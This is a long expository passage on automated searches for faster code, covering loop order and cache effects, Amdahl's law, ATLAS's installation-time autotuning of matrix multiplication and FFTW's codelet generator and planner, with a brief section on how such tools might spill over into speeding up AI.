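# Automated search for faster code, from ATLAS and FFTW to AlphaDev, and its effect on AI

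## How a program can search for faster code

Search-based program optimization uses one program to find a faster version of another. The searching program generates candidate versions, checks that they compute the right result, times them or estimates their speed, and keeps the best. According to *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020), the idea of searching exhaustively through short sequences of machine instructions goes back to a 1987 paper by Massalin. Engineers have since built search programs for matrix multiplication (ATLAS), Fourier transforms (FFTW), image processing (Halide), sorting (AlphaDev), and compiler settings. The usual target is a kernel, which is a small routine, such as a matrix multiplication or a three-element sort, that larger programs call so often that saving a few nanoseconds per call adds up.

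### Why programs with the same output differ in speed

Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products, c_ij = Σ_k a_ik · b_kj. A simple program computes all the entries with three nested loops, over the rows i, the columns j, and the position k within each sum. The loops can nest in six orders, and all six give the same answer. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on software performance, Chen (2025) reports how long each order takes in C on an Intel server, for matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

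| Loop order, outer to inner | Running time (s) | Last-level cache miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i, k, j | 177.68 | 1.0% |
| k, i, j | 179.21 | 1.0% |
| j, i, k | 1,080.61 | 8.6% |
| i, j, k | 1,155.77 | 7.7% |
| k, j, i | 3,032.82 | 15.4% |
| j, k, i | 3,056.63 | 15.4% |

The slowest order takes about 17 times as long as the fastest, mostly because of where the data are stored. Main memory is large and slow. Caches are smaller, faster memories between main memory and the processor that hold recently used data. Chen's machine had 60 GB of main memory and three levels of cache, of 25 MB, 256 KB and 32 KB, with the smallest closest to the processor. Data move between memory and cache in 64-byte blocks called cache lines, each of which holds eight matrix entries.

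The language C stores a matrix row by row. When the innermost loop runs over j, the program reads along rows and uses all eight numbers in each line it fetches. When the innermost loop runs over i, the program reads down columns, and each step jumps 32 KB ahead, the length of a full row. It then uses only one number from each line it fetches, and the cache has often discarded the line by the time the program needs the next number in it. A cache miss is an access to data that the cache does not hold. The miss rates in the table closely follow the running times, although the order i, j, k has a lower miss rate than j, i, k and still takes longer.

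Besides changing the loop order, a programmer can divide the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache while the program reuses them. In Chen's tests on 18 processor cores, a version that did this recursively reduced misses in the smallest cache from 8.6 billion to 64 million and the running time from 3.04 to 1.30 seconds.

Registers, the few storage slots inside a processor core that instructions operate on directly, are closer still to the arithmetic. Some hold several numbers, and a vector instruction applies one operation to all of them at once. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, used a newer machine with 32 vector registers of eight numbers each. A hand-vectorized version took 0.052 seconds, compared with 0.824 for the best code the compiler produced with vector instructions. Part of the gain came from keeping a block of the result in registers throughout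 the calculation, which used them as an extra, faster cache. In Schardl's small example with four-number vectors, this reduced the loads and stores needed for 16 results from 208 to 88.

Sorting and searching face a different obstacle. A modern processor uses a pipeline, which means it starts work on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones. At a conditional jump ("if x is smaller than y, continue there, otherwise here"), it predicts the result of the comparison instead of waiting for it. After a wrong prediction it has to flush and refill the pipeline, which takes many cycles, as *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) explains. Branch predictors are often right more than 95% of the time, according to *Array Layouts for Comparison-Based Searching* (2015), but they cannot do better than 50% in a binary search, where the two results of each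 comparison are about equally likely.

Branchless code avoids the problem by selecting values with conditional instructions instead of jumping. *BlockQuicksort* (2016) describes two ways to do it. One is a conditional move, which copies a value only if a condition holds, while the program continues along the same path in either case. The other is to treat the outcome of a comparison as the number 0 or 1 and calculate with it. In the binary-search experiments, the branchless version was much faster than the branching version on smaller arrays, but slower on arrays with more than 2^22 (about four million) elements. This is probably because a conditional move has to wait for its comparison, whereas a processor that has predicted a jump can start fetching the next element from slow memory before the comparison finishes.

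### What an ordinary compiler leaves undone

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and already does a good deal of optimization. For the fastest loop order, Chen's compiler cut the running time from 177.54 seconds with optimization off to 54.63 seconds at its second optimization level. The third and most aggressive level was slightly slower, at 55.58 seconds.

Compilers mostly apply fixed rules in a fixed sequence of phases. The University of Richmond lecture slides *Superoptimization* describe this as solving a search problem without searching, and show why it loses speed using two phases that interfere with each other. Instruction scheduling reorders instructions to keep the processor busy, which can make a value occupy a register for longer. Register allocation assigns values to registers, and reusing a register can create dependencies that prevent reordering. Whichever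 phase runs first restricts the other. No single order is best for every program, so compiler writers choose one that does well on average.

Compilers are designed that way because programmers compile constantly and want the result in seconds. But however many rewrite rules a compiler contains, its output isn't guaranteed to be the fastest possible, which is the starting point of *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016). Compilers can differ even in whether they use a jump or a conditional move. In *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020), some compilers turned a swap of two integers into conditional moves, while others defaulted to jumps.

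Chen's final hand-tuned version took 0.39 seconds on all 18 cores, close to the speed of Intel's own library. Chen also warns students that most programs can't be sped up as much as matrix multiplication.

### The loop: generate, check, measure

The systems from ATLAS to AlphaDev all run a version of the same loop. They generate a candidate program, check that it computes the right result, measure or predict how fast it runs, keep or discard it, and start again. They differ in their search space, their search method and how they check correctness.

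The search space is the set of candidate programs a system can reach. Suppose a matrix multiplication can use six loop orders, ten block sizes in each of three dimensions, and five settings for how many steps the innermost loop performs per pass. That makes 30,000 versions, and testing them all at one second each takes more than eight hours. Real spaces can contain millions or billions of configurations, according to *Efficient Construction of Large Search Spaces for Auto-Tuning* (2025), and just listing the valid ones can take minutes to days, because many combinations violate a hardware or code constraint. Spaces of raw instruction sequences grow even faster. With 100 possible instructions at each position, there are 10^20 sequences of length ten.

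How a system checks its candidates depends on how it makes them. If it can only produce equivalent versions, such as the six loop orders, they need little checking, though adding fractional numbers in a different order can change the rounding. If it assembles arbitrary instructions, nearly all candidates are wrong, so it needs a quick way to reject them. It usually runs each candidate on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

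A candidate can pass such tests and still be wrong. The Richmond slides give the example of a routine that flips every bit of a register and a candidate that fills the register with ones. The two agree if the only test input is zero. A theorem prover compares logical formulas for the two programs over all possible inputs and finds an input on which they differ. The system can then add that input to its tests and resume the search. Proofs are slow, so a system can attempt them only for candidates that have passed the faster tests.

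Calculating a candidate's cost involves the same trade-off between speed and reliability. The cost function is the number that the search tries to lower, usually a combination of errors with running time or program length. The system can time the candidate by running it, or it can use a cost model, which is a formula or trained network that predicts the time without running anything. A simple cost model adds up the average duration of each instruction. The Richmond slides call this a gross oversimplification and recommend running and timing the best few candidates at the end.

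Schardl's experiments show that code can run slower even when it executes fewer instructions and loads less data. One version of the matrix kernel executed slightly fewer instructions than another and loaded less than half as much from the nearest cache, but it took 0.063 seconds while the other took 0.052. The slower version relied on instructions that rearrange numbers within a register, and on that processor a single execution unit handled all of them while also doing part of the arithmetic. Schardl suggests that the result might reverse on the next generation of processors, which can run some of these instructions on another unit.

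Timing only one call can also be misleading. The MIT course had timed programs that multiplied the matrices once, and the hand-tuned code narrowly beat Intel's library. Schardl found that a first call runs slower than later ones. With repeated calls, the library took about 0.30 seconds, clearly faster than the hand-tuned code.

The system must also choose which program to try next. If there are few candidates, it can try them all. Random sampling never gets stuck, but it may miss an excellent program next to one it has tried. Hill climbing makes small changes and keeps only improvements. It finds the best program nearby and then stops, even if a much better one lies further off. A common compromise is to accept a worse program with some probability, so that the search can leave a poor neighborhood. Other systems train a model to pick promising candidates.

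### Autotuning and superoptimization

Most of the history involves two families of search. One is autotuning, which means choosing among many equivalent versions of a program by measuring or predicting their speed on the target machine. People decide in advance what may vary, typically settings such as the number of parallel threads and the block sizes of loops (*Tuning the Tuner*, 2025), and an optimization algorithm explores the combinations. The goal is usually speed, though it can be energy use (*Constraint-aware Optimization in Auto-Tuning*, 2026). The best and worst settings frequently differ by a factor of ten in performance, according to *Accelerating Transfer-Learning-Based Autotuning with Predictive LLVM IR Performance Ranking* (2026).

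Superoptimization means searching over instruction sequences for a faster or shorter program that computes the same result. Nobody lists the alternatives beforehand, so the search can find a sequence that no programmer or compiler rule would have produced. It also spends much of its effort on incorrect programs. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) combined correctness and speed in one cost function so that their random search could pass through incorrect programs on the way to correct ones. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) reserves the term for searches at the level of the instruction set, which excludes searches over the order of a compiler's phases because the compiler still writes the instructions.

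An autotuner may also need to search again when the processor or input size changes, which is the main argument for automating the work. Even the number of cores in use can change which code is fastest. On 48 cores, Schardl's kernel took 0.052 seconds and Intel's library took 0.061, but on 24 cores of the same machine the kernel took 0.092 seconds and the library took 0.082. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) adds that the search has to save at least as much time in later runs as it takes, so the method suits kernels that run very often.

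### What a faster kernel does for a whole program

A program that calls a kernel twice as fast does not itself run twice as fast, because the rest of its work takes as long as before. The rule for this is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) argued in words, without an equation, that the parts of a computation that must run one step after another limit what parallel processors can gain. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form, which covers any partial improvement:

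overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and s is the speedup of that share. The unaffected part still takes 1 − f of the original time, and the improved part takes f/s.

If a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 70 of them in one kernel, doubling the kernel's speed cuts the total to 65 seconds, making the program about 1.54 times as fast. A second doubling saves another 17.5 seconds, but this speeds up the program by a further factor of only about 1.37, because the kernel now takes a smaller share of the total time. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the other 30 seconds would remain, limiting the overall speedup to a factor of about 3.33. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) makes the same point with a function that takes 75 percent of the time, which limits the speedup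 to a factor of four.

The fraction of running time spent in the kernel, f, depends on the program that calls it. Doubling the speed of a sorting routine helps a great deal in a program that mostly sorts, but saves only half a percent of the running time in one that spends 1% of its time sorting. Users can therefore learn little from a kernel's published speedup until someone has measured how much time their own program spends in it.

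### Narrow systems and spillover

A narrow search system is a program that searches one fixed, formally defined space of programs and can do nothing else. An autotuner for block sizes, for example, can only output block sizes, and with a thousand times more computing power it would output better ones, or the same ones sooner. It has no model of people, of itself, or of what the kernel is for, and it doesn't need one because people have supplied the space, the check and the cost function. A narrow system can still use a trained neural network to guide the search, as long as the network only ranks or proposes candidates within the given space.

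This definition limits what a search can produce, but not who uses the result. Someone who wanted faster software without speeding up AI development might hope that such narrow tools would provide it. Can a system that only makes computing faster avoid making AI faster?

A search for faster code in other software might spill over into AI in two ways. Direct spillover occurs when code found by a search for general use runs inside AI training, which adjusts a neural network's parameters on data, or inference, which is the use of the trained network. For example, a neural-network program might call a matrix routine that a search had made faster for physicists. Amdahl's law would give the size of this spillover, with f as the share of the network's running time spent in the routine. Method spillover occurs when people apply a search technique built for other software to AI software. The code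 from the original search may then play no part in AI, but engineers must define a new search space, check and cost function for the AI program they want to speed up.

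## ATLAS: tuning matrix multiplication by trial on each machine

BLAS, the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, is a standard interface for vector and matrix routines. Scientific programs, and later neural-network software, came to rely on it for much of their arithmetic. The standard specifies what each routine computes, and library suppliers write their own code to do it. In the 1990s anyone could use a free reference version in Fortran, but its writers had not tried to make it fast. Most fast versions came from computer manufacturers, whose programmers tuned them by hand for each processor.

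Whaley and Dongarra (1998), in *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software*, write that hand tuning was tedious and expensive, so companies did it only for machines with a large enough market. The two started ATLAS because they needed efficient matrix multiplication on Pentium computers running Linux, which had none. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, add that tuning for one machine typically took experts many months, by which time the processor was usually well on its way to being obsolete.

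ATLAS's developers concentrated on matrix multiplication because tuning can speed it up the most. By their rough estimate, tuning speeds up routines that combine two vectors by 0 to 15%, and those that combine a matrix with a vector by 10 to 300%. Routines that combine two matrices can become orders of magnitude faster. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² input numbers, so a program can use each number n times if it keeps that number close to the processor. The other matrix-matrix routines in BLAS can do most of their work by calling matrix multiplication, so one fast kernel speeds them all up.

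### PHiPAC, ATLAS and AEOS

Bilmes, Asanović and colleagues (1997) presented PHiPAC, a forerunner of ATLAS, in *Optimizing Matrix Multiply using PHiPAC*. They worked out guidelines for writing C code that compilers translate well, then wrote programs that generate such code from a list of settings. PHiPAC generated and timed separate code for each variant of each operation, so installing it usually took days.

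Whaley and Dongarra put everything that depends on the machine into one routine, which multiplies two small square blocks of a fixed size. Ordinary C code that is the same on every machine divides larger problems into these blocks. Installation therefore tunes only one main routine and takes one or two hours for each numerical precision. Whaley and Dongarra don't claim that their approach is better in general, and PHiPAC would probably be faster on very small matrices, where ATLAS's extra copying takes more time than it saves. According to *BLISlab* (2016), a tutorial on matrix multiplication, ATLAS made automatic tuning of BLAS libraries mainstream.

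By 2000 the ATLAS developers were calling the general method Automated Empirical Optimization of Software, or AEOS. An AEOS package is an autotuner that times its candidates on the user's machine instead of predicting their speed. It needs an isolated kernel, a way to vary the code, reliable timers and a search method. The code can be varied by changing a number, such as the block size, or by using different source code, written by a generator or by people. ATLAS had no generator for matrix-vector routines at that point and timed a set of handwritten versions.

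### How much memory traffic blocking saves

Each of the n³ multiplications needs one number from matrix A and one from matrix B. If the cache never keeps a number until its next use, the program loads about 2n³ numbers from memory. Now divide the matrices into square blocks with NB rows and NB columns. Multiplying one block of A by one block of B loads 2NB² numbers and performs NB³ multiplications. The whole product requires (n/NB)³ of these block multiplications, so the number of loads is

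(n/NB)³ × 2NB² = 2n³/NB

For n = 1,024 and NB = 64, this reduces the loads from about 2.15 billion to 33.6 million, with the same amount of arithmetic. (The count leaves out the traffic for the result matrix.)

Larger blocks save more loads, as long as they fit in the cache. A 32 KB cache holds 4,096 eight-byte numbers, so a single square block can have a side of at most 64, since 64² = 4,096. If the cache had to hold a block from each of the three matrices, the side could be at most 36, because 3 × 36² is 3,888 and 3 × 37² is 4,107. The number of loads in the example would then rise to about 60 million.

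Whaley and Dongarra's routine keeps one block of A in the cache and goes through the block of B column by column, so it needs room for only the block of A, two columns of B and one cache line of the result. They call it a common misconception that all the blocks have to fit. The routine needs room for a second column because caches typically discard whatever has gone unused longest. With room for two, that is always the column the program has just finished with, so the block of A stays in the cache. The best block side for a 32 KB cache is therefore much closer to 64 than to 36.

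A larger second-level cache can further reduce traffic to main memory. If the cache can hold NB full rows of A and NB full columns of B, the program needs to load one of the matrices only once, and the total becomes n² + n³/NB, or about 18 million in the example. If the cache can hold one entire matrix and a strip of the other, the total is only 2n², about 2.1 million. ATLAS could divide the work to suit one cache beyond the first level, which made a difference of up to 20% on some DEC Alpha machines. The person installing the 1998 version had to supply the size of this cache, while the 2000 version found a usable value by trial.

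ATLAS also copies large matrices before multiplying them, so that each block occupies one continuous stretch of memory. For n × n matrices, copying takes time proportional to n² and multiplication takes time proportional to n³, so the copy saves time only above a certain size. That size varies between machines, and the installer finds it by timing the multiplication with and without the copy.

### The search at installation

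Before timing any matrix code, the installer measures basic properties of the processor. To find the size of the first-level cache, it makes a fixed number of memory accesses over smaller and smaller ranges and looks for the largest jump in speed. It tries only powers of two, so it would probably mistake a 48 KB cache for a 32 KB one. It then times short arithmetic sequences to find out whether code runs faster with a combined multiply-add instruction, how long an operation takes to produce its result, and roughly how many registers the code can use. Knowing which type of arithmetic instruction to use halves the number of cases to search.

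Next, the code generator writes C versions of the block multiplication, and the installer compiles and times them. *A Comparison of Empirical and Model-driven Optimization* (Yotov, Li and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the order of the search from ATLAS's source code. The installer searches for the block size first, using rough guesses for all the other settings. It tries sides from 16 to 80 in steps of four, as long as one block fits in the first-level cache.

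After choosing a block size, the installer varies how far to unroll the loops over rows and columns. Unrolling means writing out several passes of a loop as one longer block of code. If the code handles *a* rows and *b* columns at once, it keeps *ab* results in registers, along with *a* numbers from A and *b* numbers from B. The installer therefore tries the combinations for which *ab* + *a* + *b* is no larger than the number of registers, minus a few that the code may need for intermediate products. On a processor with 32 registers, four rows and four columns use 24 of them. Each step then loads eight numbers and performs 16 multiplications, whereas a plain loop loads two numbers for every multiplication.

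The installer then tries unrolling the innermost loop by different amounts. More unrolling leaves fewer loop instructions to execute, but the code must still fit in the instruction cache. Next, the installer tunes the order of the instructions. An addition that immediately follows the multiplication it depends on must wait several cycles for the product, so the generator puts unrelated instructions between the two. The installer tries gaps of one to six, then different ways of grouping the loads. Whaley and colleagues also describe searching the block sizes again after choosing how much to unroll.

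Tuning the settings one at a time is much quicker than testing every combination, but it can miss two settings that work well only together. This is presumably why the second pass is worth the time.

Matrices whose sides are not multiples of NB leave strips at the edges. Covering every possible leftover shape would require NB³ routines, or 262,144 for a block side of 64. Most of the leftover work involves pieces that are shorter than NB in only one dimension, so the 1998 version generated about 4NB routines, or 256.

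A search can choose code that is slower in practice if it times each candidate with the data already in cache. Whaley and Dongarra timed DEC's library on 60-by-60 matrices in two ways. The library reached 443 million operations per second when they ran the multiplication five times and kept the best result, but 148 million when they cleared the cache first. ATLAS clears the cache before timing because real programs often call the routine with their data still in main memory.

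### ATLAS against vendor libraries and untuned code

The 1998 results include speeds, in millions of arithmetic operations per second, for multiplying two 500-by-500 matrices of eight-byte numbers. They cover all three kinds of code on seven machines.

| Machine | ATLAS | Vendor library | Untuned Fortran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEC AlphaStation 600, 266 MHz | 315.1 | 289.4 | 85.5 |
| HP PA-8000, 180 MHz | 594.8 | 543.1 | 38.7 |
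| IBM Power2, 135 MHz | 446.4 | 471.7 | 153.4 |
| Intel Pentium Pro, 200 MHz | 146.2 | 145.4 | 18.3 |
| Intel Pentium II, 300 MHz | 206.6 | 186.6 | 21.6 |
| SGI R5000, 180 MHz | 106.3 | 66.4 | 14.2 |
| SGI R10000, 195 MHz | 319.4 | 288.4 | 98.8 |

ATLAS was about three to 15 times as fast as the untuned Fortran, and faster than the vendor library on every machine except the IBM. In a separate set of runs on 15 machines, it beat the vendor library on nine and lost on six at this matrix size. At worst, it was 8% behind, on a 200 MHz Sun Ultra2. Some of these comparisons were uneven because Whaley and Dongarra didn't have HP's best library for one of the nine, an HP 9000/735, and Intel had no official library for Linux, so they used an unofficial one.

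The vendors had also tuned some routines much more carefully than others. On the same Sun, the vendor's general matrix multiplication ran at 277 million operations per second and ATLAS's at 256 million. For multiplication by a triangular matrix, the vendor's routine ran at 123 million and ATLAS's at 263 million. Whaley and colleagues later reported results for all the matrix-matrix routines on two machines, a 200 MHz UltraSPARC and a 533 MHz DEC Alpha, and found the same unevenness on both. For general matrix multiplication alone, they compared 13 machines, including a 600 MHz AMD Athlon and a 550 MHz Pentium III. ATLAS did worst against the vendor's code on the UltraSPARC. On the Alpha, which they considered more typical, the two were much closer in speed.

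The gains were smaller in a complete calculation. On the Pentium II, ATLAS multiplied matrices almost ten times as fast as the untuned Fortran. At the same matrix size, it was 3.1 times as fast for LU factorization, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. The factorization also called vector and matrix-vector routines, for which the ATLAS version still used the untuned code.

ATLAS produced slow code on two machines. On Intel's i860 it reached at most 12 million operations per second, while the system's own routine exceeded 40 million. Rewriting the kernel in Fortran brought it close to that speed, so the C compiler probably caused the slowdown. On the Cray T3E, ATLAS was also far slower than the vendor library, and Whaley and Dongarra couldn't tell whether the cause was the compiler or the lack of a third-level cache.

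### Replacing the search with a formula

By 2003 many people believed only timing could produce code this fast, because a formula would be too crude to capture how a real processor behaves. Yotov and colleagues tested this by calculating ATLAS's settings instead of searching for them. They kept the same code generator, so any difference in speed had to come from the settings.

Their formula for the block size counts what has to stay in the cache, namely a block of A, two columns of B, and one column and one further number of the result. Ignoring some rounding to whole cache lines, this gives

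NB² + 3NB + 1 ≤ the number of values the cache can hold

For a 32 KB cache, the largest side that fits is 62, which requires room for 4,031 numbers, while 63 would require 4,159. They used similar calculations for the unrolling and took the hardware measurements from ATLAS's own initial tests. The speeds below are for the block multiplication, in millions of operations per second.

| Machine | Block side, search | Block side, formula | Speed, search | Speed, formula |
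| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGI R12000, 270 MHz | 64 | 62 | 457 | 453 |
| Sun UltraSPARC III, 900 MHz | 48 | 88 | 1,287 | 1,052 |
| Intel Pentium III Xeon, 550 MHz | 40 | 42 | 394 | 384 |

The formula's code was about 1% slower than the search's on the SGI, 2.5% slower on the Intel machine and 18% slower on the Sun. Roughly half of the gap on the Sun came from the block size, and the rest from leaving the wrong distance between multiplications and additions. For complete matrices with sides above 4,000, the formula's code was about 30% faster on the SGI. For matrices this large, ATLAS used code that skips the copying step. The search had chosen blocks of side 64 for that code, and the formula had chosen blocks of side 45. The larger blocks caused more misses in the TLB, a small table in which the processor keeps recent translations of memory addresses.

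Good settings matter. On the Intel machine, a block size 10% away from the best one could reduce the speed by 10%, and handling three rows and one column at a time instead of one row and three columns changed the speed by a third. But people who understood the hardware could calculate most of these settings. ATLAS had been at least three times as fast as untuned code on the 1998 machines, so most of that advantage must have come from what people had built into the generator, such as blocking and the use of registers. On these three machines, the settings found by search made the code between 1% and about 20% faster than those from a good formula.

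I would be wary of concluding from this that search was unnecessary.

The formula worked because its designers knew exactly what code the generator would produce. Singh and Weaver object in *Learning Models in Self-Optimizing Systems* that such models require a deep understanding of both the processor and the algorithm, and can take years to devise. Yotov and colleagues themselves wrote that nobody yet knew how to derive such equations automatically, and they left open whether a formula could replace the search in FFTW, which chooses between algorithms as well as settings.

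Both methods missed the best block size on the SGI. When Yotov and colleagues tried larger blocks, the speed peaked at about 525 million operations per second with blocks roughly 450 on a side, about 15% faster than either method had achieved. They suspected that this size suited the second-level cache. ATLAS never tried it because its search range was limited by the size of the first-level cache, and the formula was also based only on that cache.

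### Why handwritten libraries pulled ahead

The vendors' handwritten libraries beat both versions of ATLAS on all three machines, by 25 to 33% on the Sun and the Intel machine. Yotov and colleagues admitted that they didn't understand the gap well. Their measurements suggest that the small blocks and the TLB misses on large matrices explain part of it.

Another likely reason is that ATLAS generated C, which left the final choice of instructions to a compiler. Whaley and colleagues describe a version of the GNU compiler for the UltraSPARC that could use only 16 of the processor's 32 floating-point registers. ATLAS therefore settled on code that needed about 16, and when a later compiler could use them all, a new search found faster code. A programmer writing machine instructions directly could have used all 32 from the start.

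Kazushige Goto, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, wrote his code by hand. Markoff (2005) profiled him in the *New York Times* article *Writing the Fastest Code, by Hand, for Fun*. Goto's library, GotoBLAS, ran on seven of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2003. Its final release came out in 2010. OpenBLAS, a project based at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took over the code and has since added handwritten kernels for newer processors.

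Fast BLAS libraries now commonly use the same division as ATLAS, with general code that cuts up and copies the matrices and a small kernel for each type of processor. Hand tuning takes less work than it did when ATLAS began, because experts have to rewrite only the kernel. Rewriting it is still a lot of work, particularly now that some processors have special units for matrix arithmetic.

The last stable release of ATLAS, version 3.10.3, came out in July 2016, while a new version of OpenBLAS came out in July 2026. For years ATLAS was often the first tuned BLAS available on a new system, and sometimes the only one. It is often slower than libraries written for a particular processor, and developers of other libraries have used it as a baseline.

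## FFTW: assembling a Fourier transform from generated parts

The discrete Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as successive samples of a sound, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present in them. Scientists and engineers use it to filter signals, process images and solve differential equations. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs,

Y_k = Σ_j x_j · ω^(jk)

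where ω is a fixed complex number with ω^n = 1. Calculating the n sums directly takes n² multiplications.

The Cooley-Tukey method, published in 1965 but known to Gauss by 1805, needs far fewer multiplications than a direct transform. If n = n1 × n2, it computes n2 transforms of size n1, multiplies the results by constants called twiddle factors, and then computes n1 transforms of size n2. A direct transform of size 1,024 takes 1,048,576 complex multiplications. Splitting it into 32 × 32 requires 64 transforms of size 32, with 1,024 multiplications each, plus 1,024 multiplications by twiddle factors. The total is 66,560, about a sixteenth as many. The small transforms can be split in the same way, which makes the total work proportional to n log n. Methods that achieve this are called fast Fourier transforms, or FFTs.

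*The Fastest Fourier Transform in the West* (Frigo and Johnson, 1997) introduced the library FFTW. Frigo and Johnson were graduate students at MIT, and one of them needed transforms for a physics program that had to run on several kinds of computer. They downloaded a dozen existing FFT programs and found that the fastest one depended on both the machine and the size of the transform. Unlike ATLAS, which tunes the settings of one method when a user installs it, FFTW chooses among many ways of splitting a transform while the user's program is running.

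### Why operation counts stopped predicting speed

For decades, researchers tried to improve on Cooley-Tukey by reducing the number of additions and multiplications, which often took up most of the running time before fast floating-point hardware became common. Johnson and Frigo (2008), in *Implementing FFTs in Practice*, put the total reduction in operations since 1965 at only about 25% for power-of-two sizes. On a 3 GHz Intel Core Duo, FFTW was 5 to 40 times as fast as a typical textbook program. Vector instructions account for part of that gap, but memory also matters a great deal.

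However a program splits a transform, it must either read its inputs from or write its outputs to locations far apart in memory. A textbook program also passes over the whole array once for each factor of two, so a transform of size 2^20 takes 20 passes. If the array doesn't fit in the cache, every pass loads all of it again. FFTW usually finishes one sub-transform before it starts the next, so once a sub-transform fits in the cache, the rest of the work on it needs no further loads from main memory.

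Frigo and Johnson's *FFTW* (1998) plots speed against operation count for the plans their program considered for a transform of size 32,768. The operation counts ranged from about 1.79 to 1.86 million, a difference of less than 4%, yet the speeds varied widely. The fastest plan did not have the fewest operations.

### genfft: a compiler for small transforms

FFTW builds large transforms out of codelets, C routines that each compute a transform of one small, fixed size. A program called genfft writes the codelets. Its input is essentially just the size of the transform, and its output is a long sequence of C statements without loops. *A Fast Fourier Transform Compiler* (Frigo, 1999) reports that generated code made up about 95% of the library.

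First, genfft picks a known algorithm for that size and writes the calculation as a graph in which each node is an addition, multiplication, or similar step. It then simplifies the graph, puts the steps in order, and prints them as C.

Many of the simplifications are ordinary algebra, such as dropping multiplications by one. Others are specific to Fourier transforms. For example, the constants in a transform often come in pairs such as 0.5 and −0.5, and C compilers store and load the two separately. By making every constant positive and turning some additions into subtractions, genfft made the codelets 10 to 15% faster without changing the number of operations.

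It also simplifies the graph with every arrow reversed. Suppose a calculation contains s = 4 × (2x + 3y). Rewriting this as 8x + 12y saves a multiplication unless other parts of the program also use 2x and 3y. In the reversed graph, the same constants appear as x = 2 × 4s and y = 3 × 4s. Here genfft can safely combine them into 8s and 12s, because this can't increase the number of operations. It then reverses the graph again to recover the original calculation.

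For some sizes, genfft produced a formula with fewer operations than the published version of the same algorithm. Frigo's example is size 13, for which genfft uses Rader's method.

| Program for size 13 | Additions | Multiplications | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most refined published version of Rader's method | 214 | 76 | 290 |
| genfft, without reversing the graph | 176 | 88 | 264 |
| genfft, with reversal | 176 | 68 | 244 |
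| Selesnick and Burrus (1996), using another method | 188 | 40 | 228 |

To Frigo's knowledge, 176 was the fewest additions anyone had achieved for this size. The method of Selesnick and Burrus, which genfft didn't include, still needed fewer operations in total. The savings in additions came from simplifications missing from the published algorithm. In one, the program computes a = b + c and d = b − c, and then adds a and d. If nothing else needs a or d, genfft can replace all three operations with 2b.

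When the input is real, about half of the work in a complex transform is redundant. Finding an efficient algorithm for this case had once merited a paper. When told that the inputs were real, genfft automatically derived such algorithms from the complex ones and matched the published operation counts.

The order of the steps matters because a processor has few registers. Suppose a transform has 16 inputs and the registers have room to compute a transform of size 4. Splitting 16 into 4 × 4 requires reading the data from memory twice, instead of the three times needed when starting with a factor of two. genfft applies this idea by cutting the graph in half, completing the first half before the second, and dividing each half again. For power-of-two sizes, Frigo proved that this keeps the traffic between registers and memory within a constant factor of the minimum, however many registers the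 processor has.

Like ATLAS, FFTW depended on compilers that its developers did not control, and a compiler can undo this work. One version of the GNU compiler rearranged the steps before assigning registers. When Frigo switched off that rearrangement on a 167 MHz UltraSPARC, the code ran 50 to 100% faster and was about half as long. For a transform of size 64, code from Digital's compiler for the Alpha ran at either about 450 or about 600 million operations per second, depending only on where the C program declared its variables.

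The codelet for size 64 has about 2,400 lines, with 912 additions and 248 multiplications. Generating it took about 75 seconds on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. On an Alpha, the codelet ran about twice as fast as Digital's own library. Making genfft correct was surprisingly easy, because the algorithms and algebraic rules were simple to write down and verify. Its bugs were obvious because they made the output completely wrong.

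Little of this involves search. An early version of genfft chose between algorithms by minimizing 4v + f, where v is the number of temporary variables and f the number of arithmetic operations. This made the code about 20% faster than always splitting by two. The 1999 version chose its algorithm by fixed rules, and Frigo used trial and error to find the method for ordering the steps. Since the whole library could be regenerated in about 15 minutes, he could quickly test each new idea.

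### The planner

The planner searches for the best way to combine the codelets. One possible plan for size 128 splits the transform into four of size 32, splits each of those into eight of size 4, and runs the size-4 codelet on each. Other codelets then multiply by the twiddle factors and combine the results.

In early versions of FFTW, the planner chose only the sequence of factors. A transform of size 1,024 = 2^10 has ten factors of two. Written in a row, they have nine gaps between them, and the plan can either split or not split at each gap. That gives 2^9 = 512 possible sequences, such as 32 × 32 or 8 × 8 × 16, including the one with no split.

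Timing every possibility soon becomes impractical, because the number doubles each time the transform doubles in size. The planner therefore uses dynamic programming, which means that it finds the best plan for each smaller size once, stores it, and reuses it whenever that size comes up. For size 4, it compares two choices: solving the transform directly, or splitting off a factor of two. For size 8 there are three, because it can solve the transform directly or split off a factor of two or four. It doesn't reconsider how to handle what remains after the split, because it already has a plan for that size. In general, size 2^m has m choices, so planning for 1,024 and all the smaller powers of two involves

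1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 55

choices in total. For size 2^20, there are 524,288 ordered ways to split but only 210 choices.

If no codelet is larger than 64, each size from 128 upwards has only six choices. For size 1,024, this reduces the total number of choices from 55 to 45, and the number of complete plans from 512 to 492.

Dynamic programming assumes that the best plan for a sub-transform is also best within a larger transform. Frigo and Johnson acknowledged in 1998 that this is false in principle. The cache may hold different data when a plan for size 32 runs inside a transform of size 1,024 than when the planner times it alone. They tried planning with and without the assumption, and kept it because it gave good results in practice.

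The best plan varied from machine to machine. For size 1,024, the planner chose 8 × 8 × 16 on an UltraSPARC and 32 × 32 on an Alpha, and its designers had no theory that could have predicted either choice.

### What the planner can express

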